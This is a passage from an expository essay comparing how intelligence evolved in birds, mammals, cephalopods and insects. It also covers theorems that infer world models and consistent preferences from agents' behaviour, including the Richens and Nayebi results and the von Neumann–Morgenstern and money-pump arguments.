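Layers are not on the list, although neuroscientists long considered them essential. Most of the mammalian cortex is a sheet with six layers, crossed by columns of connected neurons. Birds have layers and columns too, but only in the sensory areas, which take up more than half of the pallium. The NCL is a cluster of neurons with no layers. Maldarelli and Güntürkün suggest that the difference comes from the kind of information each area handles. Signals from the eye arrive as a map, with neighbouring points in the scene next to each other, and a flat sheet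 preserves the map. If the brain has to analyse each point for several properties, such as edges, brightness and colour, it needs several sheets, and the obvious arrangement is a stack. Rules and plans do not arrive as a map, so the NCL, which handles them, has no similar need for layers.

If this is right, two brains will match in layout where the problem has a particular structure, and may differ elsewhere. Some of the bird's layered areas develop from different parts of the embryo than the mammals' layered cortex does, which suggests that layers evolved more than once. Both brains also share a large-scale wiring pattern, in which specialised modules connect through a few densely linked hubs, including the NCL in pigeons and the prefrontal cortex in mammals. But this pattern is common among animals of all levels of ability, probably because it keeps connections short, so it does not explain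 why some are clever.

Mammals and birds evidently make memories last in different ways. In mammals, the hippocampus, a region essential for remembering events, exchanges signals with the cortex during sleep, which helps to make memories last. Birds also have a hippocampus, and those that store food need it to find their hiding places. But birds lack the connection between the hippocampus and the prefrontal area, as well as the main rhythms of the exchange seen in mammals. Even so, some birds store food in thousands of places and find it again.

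### Similar circuits from different cells

Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether birds and mammals evolved their circuits separately. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* traces the dispute to the 1960s, when the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten studied the dorsal ventricular ridge, a region of the bird pallium, and found circuits like those of the mammalian cortex. Karten concluded in 1969 that both groups had inherited these circuits from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles later compared embryos and found that the ridge and the cortex grow from different parts of the pallium, which pointed to separate origins. For years, supporters of common inheritance studied adult brains, while supporters of separate origins studied embryos.

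In February 2025, the journal *Science* published three papers that brought the two kinds of evidence together. The first, *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, 2025), traced when each type of neuron formed in chickens, mice and geckos and where it ended up, using the genes active in each cell to identify its type. The adult circuits were much alike, as Karten had found, but their neurons had formed at different times, in a different order and in different regions of the embryo. In *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (Stockholm University, 2025), one of the researchers compared the circuits to the wings of birds and bats, which do the same job but develop in very different ways.

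The second paper, *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (2025), compared the cell types of the chicken pallium with those of mice and reptiles. The excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, had diverged between the groups everywhere except in the hippocampus. Bastienne Zaremba, one of the researchers, concluded that the same circuit can evolve from different kinds of cells. The team also found that neurons from different regions of a bird embryo can mature into the same type, which weakens the assumption that a cell's birthplace determines what it becomes.

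Both papers favour convergence, but the second also found much inheritance. Birds share most of their types of inhibitory neuron (neurons that quieten others) with mammals and reptiles, and the excitatory neurons of the hippocampus are similar across the groups. In the third paper, Nikolai Hecker, Niklas Kempynck and colleagues used deep learning to compare the stretches of DNA that switch genes on and off. They found that mice, chickens and humans share some of these stretches that influence the development of the cortex or the dorsal ventricular ridge.

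As with *Pax-6* and eyes, the question is whether this shared machinery causes the similarity between the circuits. The shared DNA probably does not dictate the whole circuit, since birds and mammals build theirs from different excitatory neurons in different places. The inhibitory neurons are harder to rule out as a cause because they are working parts of the adult circuits. Nobody knows whether the circuits would have turned out so similar without them.

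A songbird study by Bradley Colquitt and colleagues shows how both sides could have found support for so long. They examined excitatory neurons in two brain regions that control song. The genes that regulate other genes, which reflect the neurons' origin, matched those of a part of the mammalian pallium that does not produce the layered cortex. But the genes involved in the neurons' activity, which reflect their function, resembled those of cortical neurons.

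The circuits also differ. *Why birds are smart* reports that the layer receiving sensory signals gets far more feedback from other layers in birds than in mammals. *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* adds that in the dorsal ventricular ridge, the neurons that receive sensory input also connect directly to the striatum, a region that helps select movements. The paper cites these differences as evidence that birds and mammals achieve similar functions by different means.

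Specialists still disagree about who was right. Maria Tosches, who studies brain development, sides with Puelles, while Güntürkün thinks the results are closer to Karten's ideas. The only birds in the three papers were chickens. The first paper establishes separate origins for sensory circuits. The circuits a raven uses to plan probably arose separately too, since the NCL belongs to the same ridge, but nobody has traced their development in comparable detail.

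### Octopuses, cuttlefish and bees

An octopus has about 500 million neurons, roughly two-thirds of them in its arms. Each arm has its own nerve cord, which can handle touch, grip and much of a reaching movement without detailed instructions from the central brain. The central brain handles vision and learning, and it starts and coordinates the arms' movements. No vertebrate divides the work this way, yet octopuses solve puzzles, unscrew jars, escape from aquarium tanks and carry shells around as shields. According to Tosches, evolution has few ways to make an intelligent brain among vertebrates, but beyond them "it's a wild west".

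Cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, have often solved the same problems as vertebrates in different ways. Nerve signals travel faster along fibres that are insulated or very thick. Vertebrates insulate their fibres with a fatty substance called myelin, while squid have giant fibres. Cephalopods also differ in how they edit RNA, the copies of genes that cells use to make proteins. Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish edit more than half of these copies, whereas humans edit very few (O'Brien, Roumbedakis and Winkelmann, 2018, *The Current State of Cephalopod Science*). Unexpectedly, the octopus also has a greatly enlarged family of protocadherins, proteins that are important for the development of neurons. Biologists had previously seen such an expansion only in vertebrates. Large nervous systems may need many of these proteins, though two lineages are too few to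 establish this.

The best evidence that cephalopods share mental abilities with vertebrates comes from studies of source memory, the ability to recall the circumstances in which one learned something. Pendleton and Clayton describe experiments in which a cue's meaning depended on the setting in which a cuttlefish had learned about it. After a delay, the experimenters presented identical-looking cues, so the animal had to remember the setting to choose correctly. Nine of ten cuttlefish learned the task within six days. After an hour's delay, every animal tested chose correctly, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, and they still did better than chance after three hours.

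In a test of self-control, cuttlefish also waited between 50 and 130 seconds for better food. Those that waited longest tended to adjust fastest when the experimenters reversed which choice led to a reward, with a strong correlation of 0.77. Self-control is also linked to general intelligence in humans and chimpanzees.

Cuttlefish have no hippocampus, so these results show that some other structure can do at least part of what the hippocampus does in remembering the context of an event. Damage to the hippocampus impairs this kind of memory in rats. In one experiment, rats smelled a series of odours and then had to choose which of two had come earlier. Healthy rats were right 71% to 80% of the time, while rats with hippocampal damage were right 58% to 67% of the time, although they could still recognise the odours. Someone who had studied only vertebrates might wrongly conclude that no animal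 can remember the context of an event without a hippocampus.

Pendleton and Clayton hesitate to call this direct convergence with corvids and apes. In their view, convergence requires similar selection pressures, and cuttlefish are largely solitary, whereas social life probably contributed to the intelligence of corvids and apes. They suggest that cuttlefish needed their abilities for hunting alone, avoiding predators and using camouflage. This is a reason to doubt that cuttlefish share the social skills of ravens, but it strengthens the case that memory and self-control would arise elsewhere. If both social and solitary animals evolve these abilities, the abilities can arise under a wider range of conditions than if they depended on life in a group.

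Insects can do a lot with very few neurons. A honeybee's brain has about a million, roughly a thousandth of the number in a raven's pallium. Yet bees learn which colours and scents signal nectar, and they can find their way home over several kilometres. In the laboratory, bees that had learned to choose the colour matching one they had just seen went on to match patterns as well, so they had learned a rule rather than a list of colours. Bee species with larger brains still tend to learn better. Insects also resemble vertebrates in how they deal with ambiguity. When people look at a picture with two possible interpretations, they usually see one at a time and switch between them. Pigeons do the same with lights that could be moving either sideways or up and down, and according to Maldarelli and Güntürkün, the effect extends from primates to insects.

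A bee may follow a matching rule by a different mechanism than a person uses. In its brain of a million neurons, the rule may depend on a small, specialised circuit, perhaps one that only registers whether a stimulus is familiar. The bee is therefore weak evidence for a shared mechanism, though it is good evidence that learning and simple generalisation do not require a large brain, and so might be common wherever animals evolve.

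### What inheritance can explain

Birds and mammals inherited many of the same brain structures. *Molecular biology of serotonergic systems in avian brains* notes that all vertebrates share the basic division into forebrain, midbrain and hindbrain, and that the midbrain and hindbrain have changed relatively little. The lower part of the forebrain, which includes the striatum, is also strikingly similar in birds and mammals. This affects how to count the four "hard to replace" features. The neurons that supply the forebrain with dopamine are in the midbrain, so both groups inherited the source. At most, they separately evolved the dense supply to a new thinking area. Both groups also inherited a pallium, and each then expanded a different part of it. Some of the similarity may therefore be Gouldian repetition, like that of the *Anolis* lizards.

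Memory for events is the clearest case where shared ancestry could explain the similarity. Jays and rats both remember what happened, where and when, and both depend for this on a hippocampus with similar excitatory neurons. On its own, this comparison is therefore poor evidence that such memory would evolve again. Cuttlefish, which also have this kind of memory, are much better evidence because their ancestors separated from ours long before the vertebrate hippocampus existed.

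Separately evolved brains are more alike in function than in layout. Insects, cephalopods, birds and mammals all learn from the results of their actions and apply what they learn to new cases. Birds, mammals and cuttlefish can also use details of a past event to guide a choice, and can give up an immediate reward for a better one later. In all these groups, the brain combines signals from several senses before the animal acts. Among bees, birds and primates, species with larger brains or more neurons tend to be better at learning or solving problems. All these animals use neurons, but they inherited them from a common ancestor, so this isn't evidence that an alien would use neurons too.

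The pallium, the hippocampus and the prefrontal-like area with its dopamine supply are known only in vertebrates. Güntürkün and colleagues leave open whether their four features apply to other animals. An octopus cannot have "associative pallial neurons", because it has no pallium, but it might have neurons with the same role. The claim would then be that an intelligent animal needs some area that combines information and keeps it available for a while. That is plausible, but it is again a claim about function and leaves the area's location and wiring mostly unspecified.

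The components of intelligence can evidently evolve more than once without producing a technological civilization. Of these lineages, only ours has built one, although the main groups of modern cephalopods arose more than 100 million years ago, and corvids and parrots have also had millions of years to do so.

Social skills may be part of what was missing. In the test battery, children aged two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees on the physical tasks but outperformed both chimpanzees and orangutans on the social ones. Some birds do learn from one another. After a few cockatoos in Sydney discovered how to open household bins, the habit spread to 44 suburbs. But a scrub-jay that stores food for the next morning cannot tell another jay why. Pendleton and Clayton think language made the difference for humans, because it allowed people to share their plans and pass them on to later generations.

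## World models, learning from reward and planning

Bees, cuttlefish, ravens and people all learn from the results of their actions, which is good evidence that selection favours such learning. It does not show that a competent agent must learn this way, have a world model or make plans. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent agent can do without an internal one and react to what it senses. To refute Brooks, someone would have to prove that every agent with certain abilities has an internal model. Researchers call a proof that infers an agent's internal structure from its performance a selection theorem.

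### The good regulator theorem

An early attempt came from the cyberneticians Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator is anything that acts to keep an outcome steady despite disturbances, as a thermostat does. In their setup, the outcome Z depends on the state of the system, S, and the regulator's response, R. They count regulation as successful if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimising its entropy:

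H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same state in different ways, with different outcomes. It could make the outcome more predictable by always choosing the response that leads to the more common result. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* gives an example with three equally likely states. A regulator that picks its response at random in one of them gets the usual outcome 5/6 of the time and another 1/6 of the time, an entropy of 0.65 bits. If it always picks the better response, the entropy falls to zero. The best regulator may still choose at random between responses that have the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby regard this as unnecessary complexity. The simplest of the best regulators therefore has one fixed response to each state, so that R = h(S) for some function h, which they call a model.

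The mathematics is sound, but it proves much less than the title claims. The function h can be constant. If one response gives the same outcome in every state, the best regulator always makes that response and needs no information about the system. The theorem also counts a regulator as good if it makes outcomes predictable, even when those outcomes are bad. A commenter on Wentworth's essay *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* gives the example of a city whose streets tend to fill with rubbish, where a regulator that does nothing can make this outcome certain. Finally, the theorem assumes that the regulator sees the state of the system directly, although a model is most useful when an agent has to infer what it cannot see.

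Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some equally successful regulators are not models, but they still concluded that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment. According to Wentworth's essay (2021), they showed only that the best noise-free regulator is *equivalent* to one that first works out the system's state and then responds to it. The best regulator need not work out the state internally.

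Wentworth's repair adds a delay and a choice of tasks. The regulator receives data and stores part of it in memory. Later it loses access to the data, and a second input determines which task it faces. If the tasks are varied enough that any difference in the system would change the best response to at least one of them, the memory must contain everything the data revealed about the system. If the memory also holds no more than it needs, it contains nothing else. A regulator that knew its task in advance could store only what that task required, just as a student who knew the exam questions could memorise the answers without learning the subject.

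In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent can keep itself or its surroundings within acceptable limits, an observer can always interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. The theorem needs very few assumptions, but the beliefs depend partly on the observer's interpretation and may be trivial, so two agents could both satisfy it without having any interesting feature in common. Control theory has a stricter result, the internal model principle. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) explains that, under suitable conditions, a controller can cancel a class of disturbances perfectly only if it contains a working copy of the process that generates them.

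### Causal models and changing circumstances

A falling barometer usually precedes a storm. An agent can use the barometer to forecast storms without knowing which causes which, until somebody tampers with the needle. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, turned this observation into a theorem. They describe the environment as a set of variables connected by cause and effect, and then change it by intervening on variables, for example by fixing a variable's value or adding noise. After each change, the agent's average score, E[U], must satisfy a regret bound:

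E[U] ≥ E\*[U] − δ

Here E\*[U] is the best possible average score after the same change, and δ is the regret, the most the agent may fall short of that score. If the agent meets this bound for a large enough set of changes, an experimenter who knows only its decisions can reconstruct which variables cause which, and with what probabilities. The experimenter mixes two interventions in varying proportions and notes when the agent changes its decision. The reconstruction is exact when δ is zero. For a small δ, the error grows in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may be missing.

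The theorem supports Minsky's claim about causes, at least for agents that can cope with many kinds of change. A species that lives in a stable habitat could manage with correlations. The proof covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as forecasts, although *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) lists a later extension to decisions that do. The theorem also doesn't hold in a few finely balanced environments where, for instance, an agent may have no reason to learn about a cause that makes its score more variable but leaves the average unchanged.

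### Extracting a world model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for agents that act on their surroundings. The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two possible actions. The probabilities of moving between states never change, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the full state and never chooses at random. It receives a goal, such as reaching one state and then another. The goal's depth is the number of steps in this sequence. Some goals can be met by completing either of two sequences.

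The agent does not have to be perfect. For every goal with a depth of at most n, it must satisfy

P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × P\*(success)

where P\* is the best possible chance of success, and δ is now a failure rate relative to the best agent. If δ is 0.2 and the best agent would succeed 60% of the time, this one must succeed at least 48% of the time.

A world model here means an estimate, P̂, of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The theorem guarantees that an experimenter can calculate such an estimate from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

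|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The error shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can pursue longer goals. Even an agent with a high failure rate must have an accurate model if it meets the bound for long enough goals.

Suppose a lamp is either dark or lit. Pressing a green button lights a dark lamp with probability 0.7, and pressing a red button always turns a lit lamp off. The buttons otherwise do nothing. An experimenter who doesn't know the 0.7 probability gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. If the agent presses green first, the lamp must light on at most k of the next ten attempts to light it, and if it presses red first, the lamp must light on more than k of them. The first press only declares the agent's choice and doesn't count as an attempt.

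| k | Chance of lighting at most k times | Chance of lighting more than k times | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Red |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Red |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Green |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Green |

The experimenter raises k from zero and watches for the agent's choice to change. A perfect agent switches from red to green at k = 7, which gives an estimate of 7/10, or 0.7. The estimate matches the lamp's true probability exactly only by luck, because a lamp with a probability of 0.68 would have produced the same switch. More attempts would give a finer estimate.

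Now suppose δ is 0.5, so the agent may choose the worse alternative whenever it is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. This allows mistakes when k is 6 or 7, but not 5 or 8. The agent must therefore switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate must lie between 0.6 and 0.8. A goal with ten attempts has depth 21, and the general formula allows an error of about 0.2 at that depth. The experimenter can repeat the procedure for every state, action and outcome to build a complete model without looking inside the agent.

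The method fails for agents with only immediate goals. An agent that wants the lamp lit after its next move will press green whether the chance of success is 70% or 1%, because red never lights it. Richens and colleagues prove that, in general, even perfect performance on such goals places no limits on what the probabilities could be. For example, if every action had the same effects, any choice would be optimal whatever those effects were. Such an agent does not need a world model, so Brooks may be right about creatures that only react to the present.

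Richens and colleagues tested the method in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. For goals involving 50 attempts, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 random steps to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals. But the researchers had built these agents with explicit world models, so the experiment tests the extraction method, not whether agents develop world models on their own.

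### How much the theorem requires

The main objection is that the theorem's conclusion is close to its premise. The goals are essentially bets about the environment, and an agent can't reliably choose between "at most seven" and "more than seven" unless something in it reflects the lamp's probability. But the proof by Richens and colleagues only requires the agent to handle a small set of these either-or tasks, and the resulting model contains enough information, in principle, to plan for any other goal in the same environment.

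A second objection is to the word "contain", because the theorem shows that the agent's choices determine the probabilities, but not that the agent stores them separately or uses them to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers apply "world model" to video generators, simulators and even ordinary policies, which are rules for choosing actions. Richens and colleagues show that the agent has information about the probabilities, and a designer could encode that information in many ways. The agent may also be ignorant of rare events, since the error can be large compared with a very small probability.

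The original proof assumes that the agent sees everything, which no animal does. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, removes this assumption and also allows agents that sometimes choose at random and do well only on average. The key step relates an agent's shortfall on a bet to how often it chooses the wrong side:

shortfall = P(wrong choice) × (better chance − worse chance) / better chance

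For the lamp with k = 6, the chances are 65% and 35%, so an agent with a 5% shortfall on this bet can choose the wrong side at most about 11% of the time.

When the agent cannot see the full state, its choices no longer reveal the underlying probabilities, because different hidden processes can produce the same observations. But an agent that does well must still remember enough to distinguish any two pasts with clearly different implications for the bets it faces. Otherwise it would bet the same way after both and lose too often after one of them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) also extends the 2025 result to agents that cannot see the full state.

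Nayebi also concludes that if two agents have almost no shortfall on the same tasks and store no more than they need, they must draw the same distinctions, although they may encode them differently. This kind of result could support an argument about independent civilizations, but it applies only to distinctions that the tasks test. If one species has to tell edible plants from poisonous ones and another lives on sunlight, the theorem gives no reason to expect the second to distinguish those plants.

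The theorems also suggest that agents that are general in different ways need different kinds of knowledge, rather than the same model in more or less detail. When two things change together, an agent may be unable to tell which affects the other. Richens and colleagues show that it can still achieve new goals perfectly well in a familiar environment. Richens and Everitt's agents need to know which affects the other, because someone may interfere with either one. Neither achieving new goals nor coping with interference requires knowing what would have happened on the same occasion if the agent had acted differently. Nayebi proves that even the exact probabilities of every action's outcomes are generally not enough to determine this.

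Richens and colleagues suggest that their result could explain how animals came to have world models without special pressure from social life. An animal that may die from a bad choice has to choose well the first time. This explanation would fit the solitary cuttlefish, but it is speculative, since nobody has shown that wild animals face enough varied, long-term choices to meet the theorem's conditions.

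### Separately trained world models

Even if agents must contain the same predictions, they may represent them differently. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*. Each of their systems combined an existing vision network, which turned an image into a list of features, with a predictor trained to forecast how an action would change those features. They used four types of vision network and five simulated tasks, including navigating a maze, pushing a block and handling a rope.

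Li and colleagues used the neighbour-overlap measure described earlier to compare the predictors' internal representations with those of one reference system. In most tasks, predictors attached to two of the other vision networks, SigLIP and MAE, became more like the reference during training. The overlap usually fell when the vision networks' features first entered the predictors and rose again as the predictors learned, so the similarity was not simply inherited from the vision networks. However, the overlap did not increase steadily with longer training.

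The predictor attached to ResNet, an older type of vision network, had the lowest similarity to the reference system throughout. It was also worse at planning on most tasks, which could explain the low similarity. But in the maze, similar performance again did not require similar representations. The ResNet predictor succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than three larger versions of the reference system, which matched the reference much more closely.

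Li and colleagues also joined the first half of one predictor to the second half of another, training only small adapters between them. A combination of the reference system and SigLIP succeeded in 90% of maze trials and 62% of trials in a task with a wall. Each original system succeeded in at least 86% of trials on both tasks. Some combinations failed almost completely. One that joined the first half of MAE to the second half of the reference system succeeded in 74% of maze trials but only 2% of wall trials, though MAE was already a weaker planner in the wall task.

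These results support partial convergence, but the systems were far from independent. All the predictors shared an architecture, training method and tasks, and their vision networks had learned from human photographs. The study also did not include the shuffling test for chance similarity. It shows that learning to predict the effects of actions can make similar systems more alike, but it does not show that an alien engineer's machine would represent those effects the same way.

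### Reward prediction error

An agent with a world model still has to learn which situations are good for it. A widespread way to do this is to compare each reward with the reward that the agent expected. The difference is the reward prediction error:

error = r + γ × V(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, and V is the total future reward it expects from a situation. The discount factor, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent then corrects its old estimate by a fraction of the error, α:

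new V(now) = V(now) + α × error

Suppose a monkey sees a light, then gets juice worth 1 and expects nothing more. If it had valued the light at 0.5, the error is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. With α = 0.2, the value of the light rises to 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, so the next drop of juice produces an error of 0.4. If the experimenter withholds the juice instead, the error is −0.6. An unexpected light also produces a positive error, because it leads the monkey to expect juice.

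In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found this pattern in the dopamine neurons of monkeys. The neurons fired in a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a monkey had learned that a light predicted the juice, the neurons responded to the light instead of the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, their activity dropped at the moment it was due. Later experiments showed that stimulating dopamine neurons could cause rats to learn about a signal they would otherwise have ignored, so the activity can itself cause learning. Some neuroscientists think other learning rules explain the recordings equally well.

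Insects have a similar circuit. In a fruit fly, each smell activates a small set of neurons in the mushroom body, a brain region important for learning. These neurons connect to output neurons that push the fly towards approaching or avoiding the smell, and dopamine changes the strength of the connections. In mammals, dopamine similarly adjusts the connections from the cortex to the striatum. Both brains therefore combine a detailed description of the situation with a much simpler signal about how things turned out.

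Mammals and insects differ in the details of how they signal reward and punishment. Many dopamine neurons in mammals fire more than usual after a good surprise and less after a bad one. Flies mostly have separate groups of dopamine neurons for reward and punishment. When a smell that a fly associates with sugar arrives without any sugar, neurons from the punishment group help cancel the old memory. The effect is partly that of a negative prediction error, although the evidence that insects calculate the full error is less direct than in mammals. In honeybees, activating a neuron that releases a different chemical, octopamine, can replace sugar during training.

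The similarity between flies and monkeys is weak evidence for convergence, because both inherited dopamine from a common ancestor and its role in learning may be just as old. The differences between their circuits suggest that evolution reworked much of the circuitry, but they don't show that the basic learning method evolved twice.

Programs that learn from rewards, a method called reinforcement learning, have used prediction errors to learn to play backgammon and video games and to control robots. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who developed the modern theory in the 1980s, drew on psychologists' models of how animals learn to associate a signal with food. The method therefore shares a source in the behaviour of Earth's animals and is not a second, independent origin. Sutton and Barto did not copy the firing of dopamine neurons, since Schultz's recordings came later.

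Arthur Samuel's draughts program of 1959 is a better candidate for an independent origin. It improved its evaluation of a position by comparing it with its evaluation of positions a few moves later, the main idea behind the modern formula. Samuel apparently took this idea from proposals for chess programs rather than from psychology.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect the rule elsewhere. An agent that has received nine rewards averaging 4, and then receives a reward of 6, can find the new average by adding a tenth of the difference, 0.2, to the old one. Any agent that keeps a running average this way already uses a prediction error. It needs to store only one number for each situation, whereas recalculating the average from scratch would require remembering every reward.

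However, an agent can learn from results without predicting rewards. It could try small random changes to its behaviour and keep those that work, much as natural selection does. This often takes far more trials, so competition should favour learning from prediction errors among creatures that have to learn quickly. The rule is therefore a strong candidate for convergence, though not a requirement, and its formula does not depend on dopamine.

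### Planning and the lookup table

Scott Garrabrant, who researches the theory of agents, asked whether anything that behaves like an agent must also be built like one. Garrabrant roughly defined an agent-like architecture as a system that searches possible actions for one that its world model predicts will achieve its goal. Garrabrant doubted that anyone could define the terms in a way that made the claim both true and useful, but thought a proof would be very valuable.

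The obvious counterexample is an enormous lookup table that lists the right action for every possible history. It could behave exactly like a planner without doing any search. Garrabrant replies that something has to produce the table, and perhaps only an agent-like process could. Writing a program that prints every possible table wouldn't help, since someone would still have to find the good one. Under the conjecture, the agent-like architecture can therefore be in the program, in its history or in the process that selected it.

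In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a chess network to play fast online games at grandmaster level without explicitly searching through future moves. But it learned from positions scored by Stockfish, a program that does search, so its training relied on planning even if the network itself does none.

Digger wasps follow elaborate routines when they stock their nests, and may repeat the same steps whenever the same stimulus returns. One could say that natural selection searched for the routine and the wasp only carries it out. Garrabrant is willing to count evolution as agent-like, but suspects that it can produce only fairly simple agent-like behaviour unless it produces creatures that search for themselves. Counting evolution as a search makes the claim easier to defend but less informative about convergence. If almost any process that finds good outcomes counts as a search,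 two civilizations could both satisfy the claim with machines whose internal workings have nothing in common.

Limits on memory are a better reply to the lookup table. An agent that receives only ten bits at each moment has 2^100 possible histories after ten moments, or more than 10^30, and no physical table could hold an action for each of them. The lamp example shows on a small scale how an agent can avoid storing every answer. Counting every number of attempts from 1 to 100 and every possible value of k, there are 5,150 bets, and the best choice in each follows from the single number 0.7.

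This argument gives an agent a strong reason to compress its knowledge, but not to search. The agent could choose well in nearly all the lamp bets by comparing k divided by the number of attempts with 0.7, without imagining any sequence of button presses. A network can similarly learn shortcuts that give good answers to many problems at once. Limited time even favours such shortcuts, since an animal that considered every possible escape route would be too slow to get away.

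The same animal can evidently use both methods, choosing an action by its outcome at one stage of training and by habit at another. In classic experiments, rats learned to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then made the food unappealing, for example by pairing it with illness. Rats with moderate training pressed less, even before pressing had brought them the unappealing food, so they apparently took the consequences into account. After long training, rats often kept pressing, apparently out of habit.

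Planning is most useful when a problem is new, the consequences are serious and there is time to think. A civilization that builds spacecraft will face many such problems, and solving them by trial and error would waste a lot of resources. Richens and colleagues also cite evidence that some agents develop planning without being given an explicit model or a search procedure. It is therefore reasonable to expect any technological species, and many of its machines, to plan, but how much they would rely on search rather than habit remains open.

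The case for necessity is strongest for the information an agent must have. An agent that can achieve many long-term goals must have information about what its actions do, one that cannot see everything must remember relevant parts of the past, and one that copes with interference must distinguish causes from correlations. None of the theorems requires a particular brain region, data format, learning rule or search method. They also don't determine the agent's own goals, because the experimenter sets the goals and infers the agent's knowledge from its choices. Recovering unknown goals from behaviour is a separate and much harder problem.

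## Goal structure, consistent preferences and common subgoals

An agent's goals have content, such as food or paperclips, and structure, such as one consistent ranking or several competing drives. Two civilizations could have entirely different goals and still structure them in the same way. They could also share many subgoals, such as securing a supply of energy, which is useful for almost anything.

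### A money pump with three contracts

The usual argument for convergence on one consistent ranking is that inconsistent agents waste resources. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, illustrates this with an academic in 1955 who is considering three contracts:

- A: a full professorship at $5,000
- B: an associate professorship at $5,500
- C: an assistant professorship at $6,000

The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the contract with the higher rank pays only slightly less. But the academic also prefers C to A, because C pays much more. Suppose the academic holds A. The dean charges $20 to exchange A for C, then $20 to exchange C for B, and then $20 to exchange B for A. The academic accepts each offer because each exchange brings a preferred contract. The academic now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the offers.

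An academic who knew all the offers in advance could avoid this trap by working backwards and stopping at C. Gustafsson therefore reverses the order. The dean first asks for $20 to leave the academic with A. If the academic refuses, the dean will offer B for A, and if the academic refuses again, C for A. The academic would accept C at the last stage, so the second stage is really a choice between B and C, and the academic would take B. The first stage is then a choice between B and A minus $20. The academic still prefers A, so pays $20 to keep a contract they already had.

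In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk on "basic AI drives", Omohundro (2009) argues that this sort of loss pushes agents towards consistency. Traders benefit from finding and exploiting each other's irrationalities, and so do competing species. These pressures correct only the weaknesses that a competitor is already exploiting. An AI that could redesign itself might also remove weaknesses that nobody had yet noticed, if doing so didn't take too many resources.

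The argument is better as an account of rationality than as a prediction. Gustafsson holds that circular preferences are irrational even if nobody meets such a dean, and does not try to show that they are harmful in practice. But convergence depends on how often agents do meet one. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, makes a similar point about inconsistent beliefs, which a clever bookmaker can also exploit. An agent that expects no such bookmakers, or refuses to bet, loses little by being inconsistent and saves the effort of correcting itself. The pressure to be consistent is therefore probably weak for most wild animals and stronger for a civilization with markets.

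Preferences can also look circular when an observer describes them too coarsely. Gustafsson discusses someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home because refusing to go mountaineering would be cowardly. Staying at home out of cowardice is a different outcome from simply staying at home, so the preferences are not circular. If every such distinction counted, any behaviour would be consistent, so Gustafsson allows only distinctions that an agent can rationally care about. An observer of aliens might not know which distinctions those are.

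### The von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly what a consistent ranking requires. Their theorem concerns lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. It has four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
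- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a given chance of X to the same chance of Y when both gambles otherwise lead to the same Z.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse than Y.

An agent meets all four conditions if and only if one can assign a number u, called a utility, to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

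EU = Σ p(outcome) × u(outcome)

To find these numbers, one can set the utility of X at 1 and Z at 0. If the agent considers Y exactly as good as a 60% chance of X and a 40% chance of Z, the utility of Y is 0.6. The agent would give up Y for a 70% chance of X, with Z otherwise, but not for a 50% chance.

The theorem applies to agents with any goals, because it does not restrict what the outcomes are. It also doesn't show that an agent loses anything by breaking the conditions, though Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, points out that writers on AI safety have often cited it as if it did. Money-pump arguments are meant to show such a loss, but they rest on further assumptions, and Gustafsson has no complete money pump for continuity.

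### Incomplete preferences

Thornley's main target is completeness. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may prefer neither, and may still prefer neither when a dollar is added to the egg. If they were indifferent, as they would be between two identical piles of banknotes, they would choose the option with the extra dollar. Philosophers say that a person who can't rank two options in this way has a preferential gap between them.

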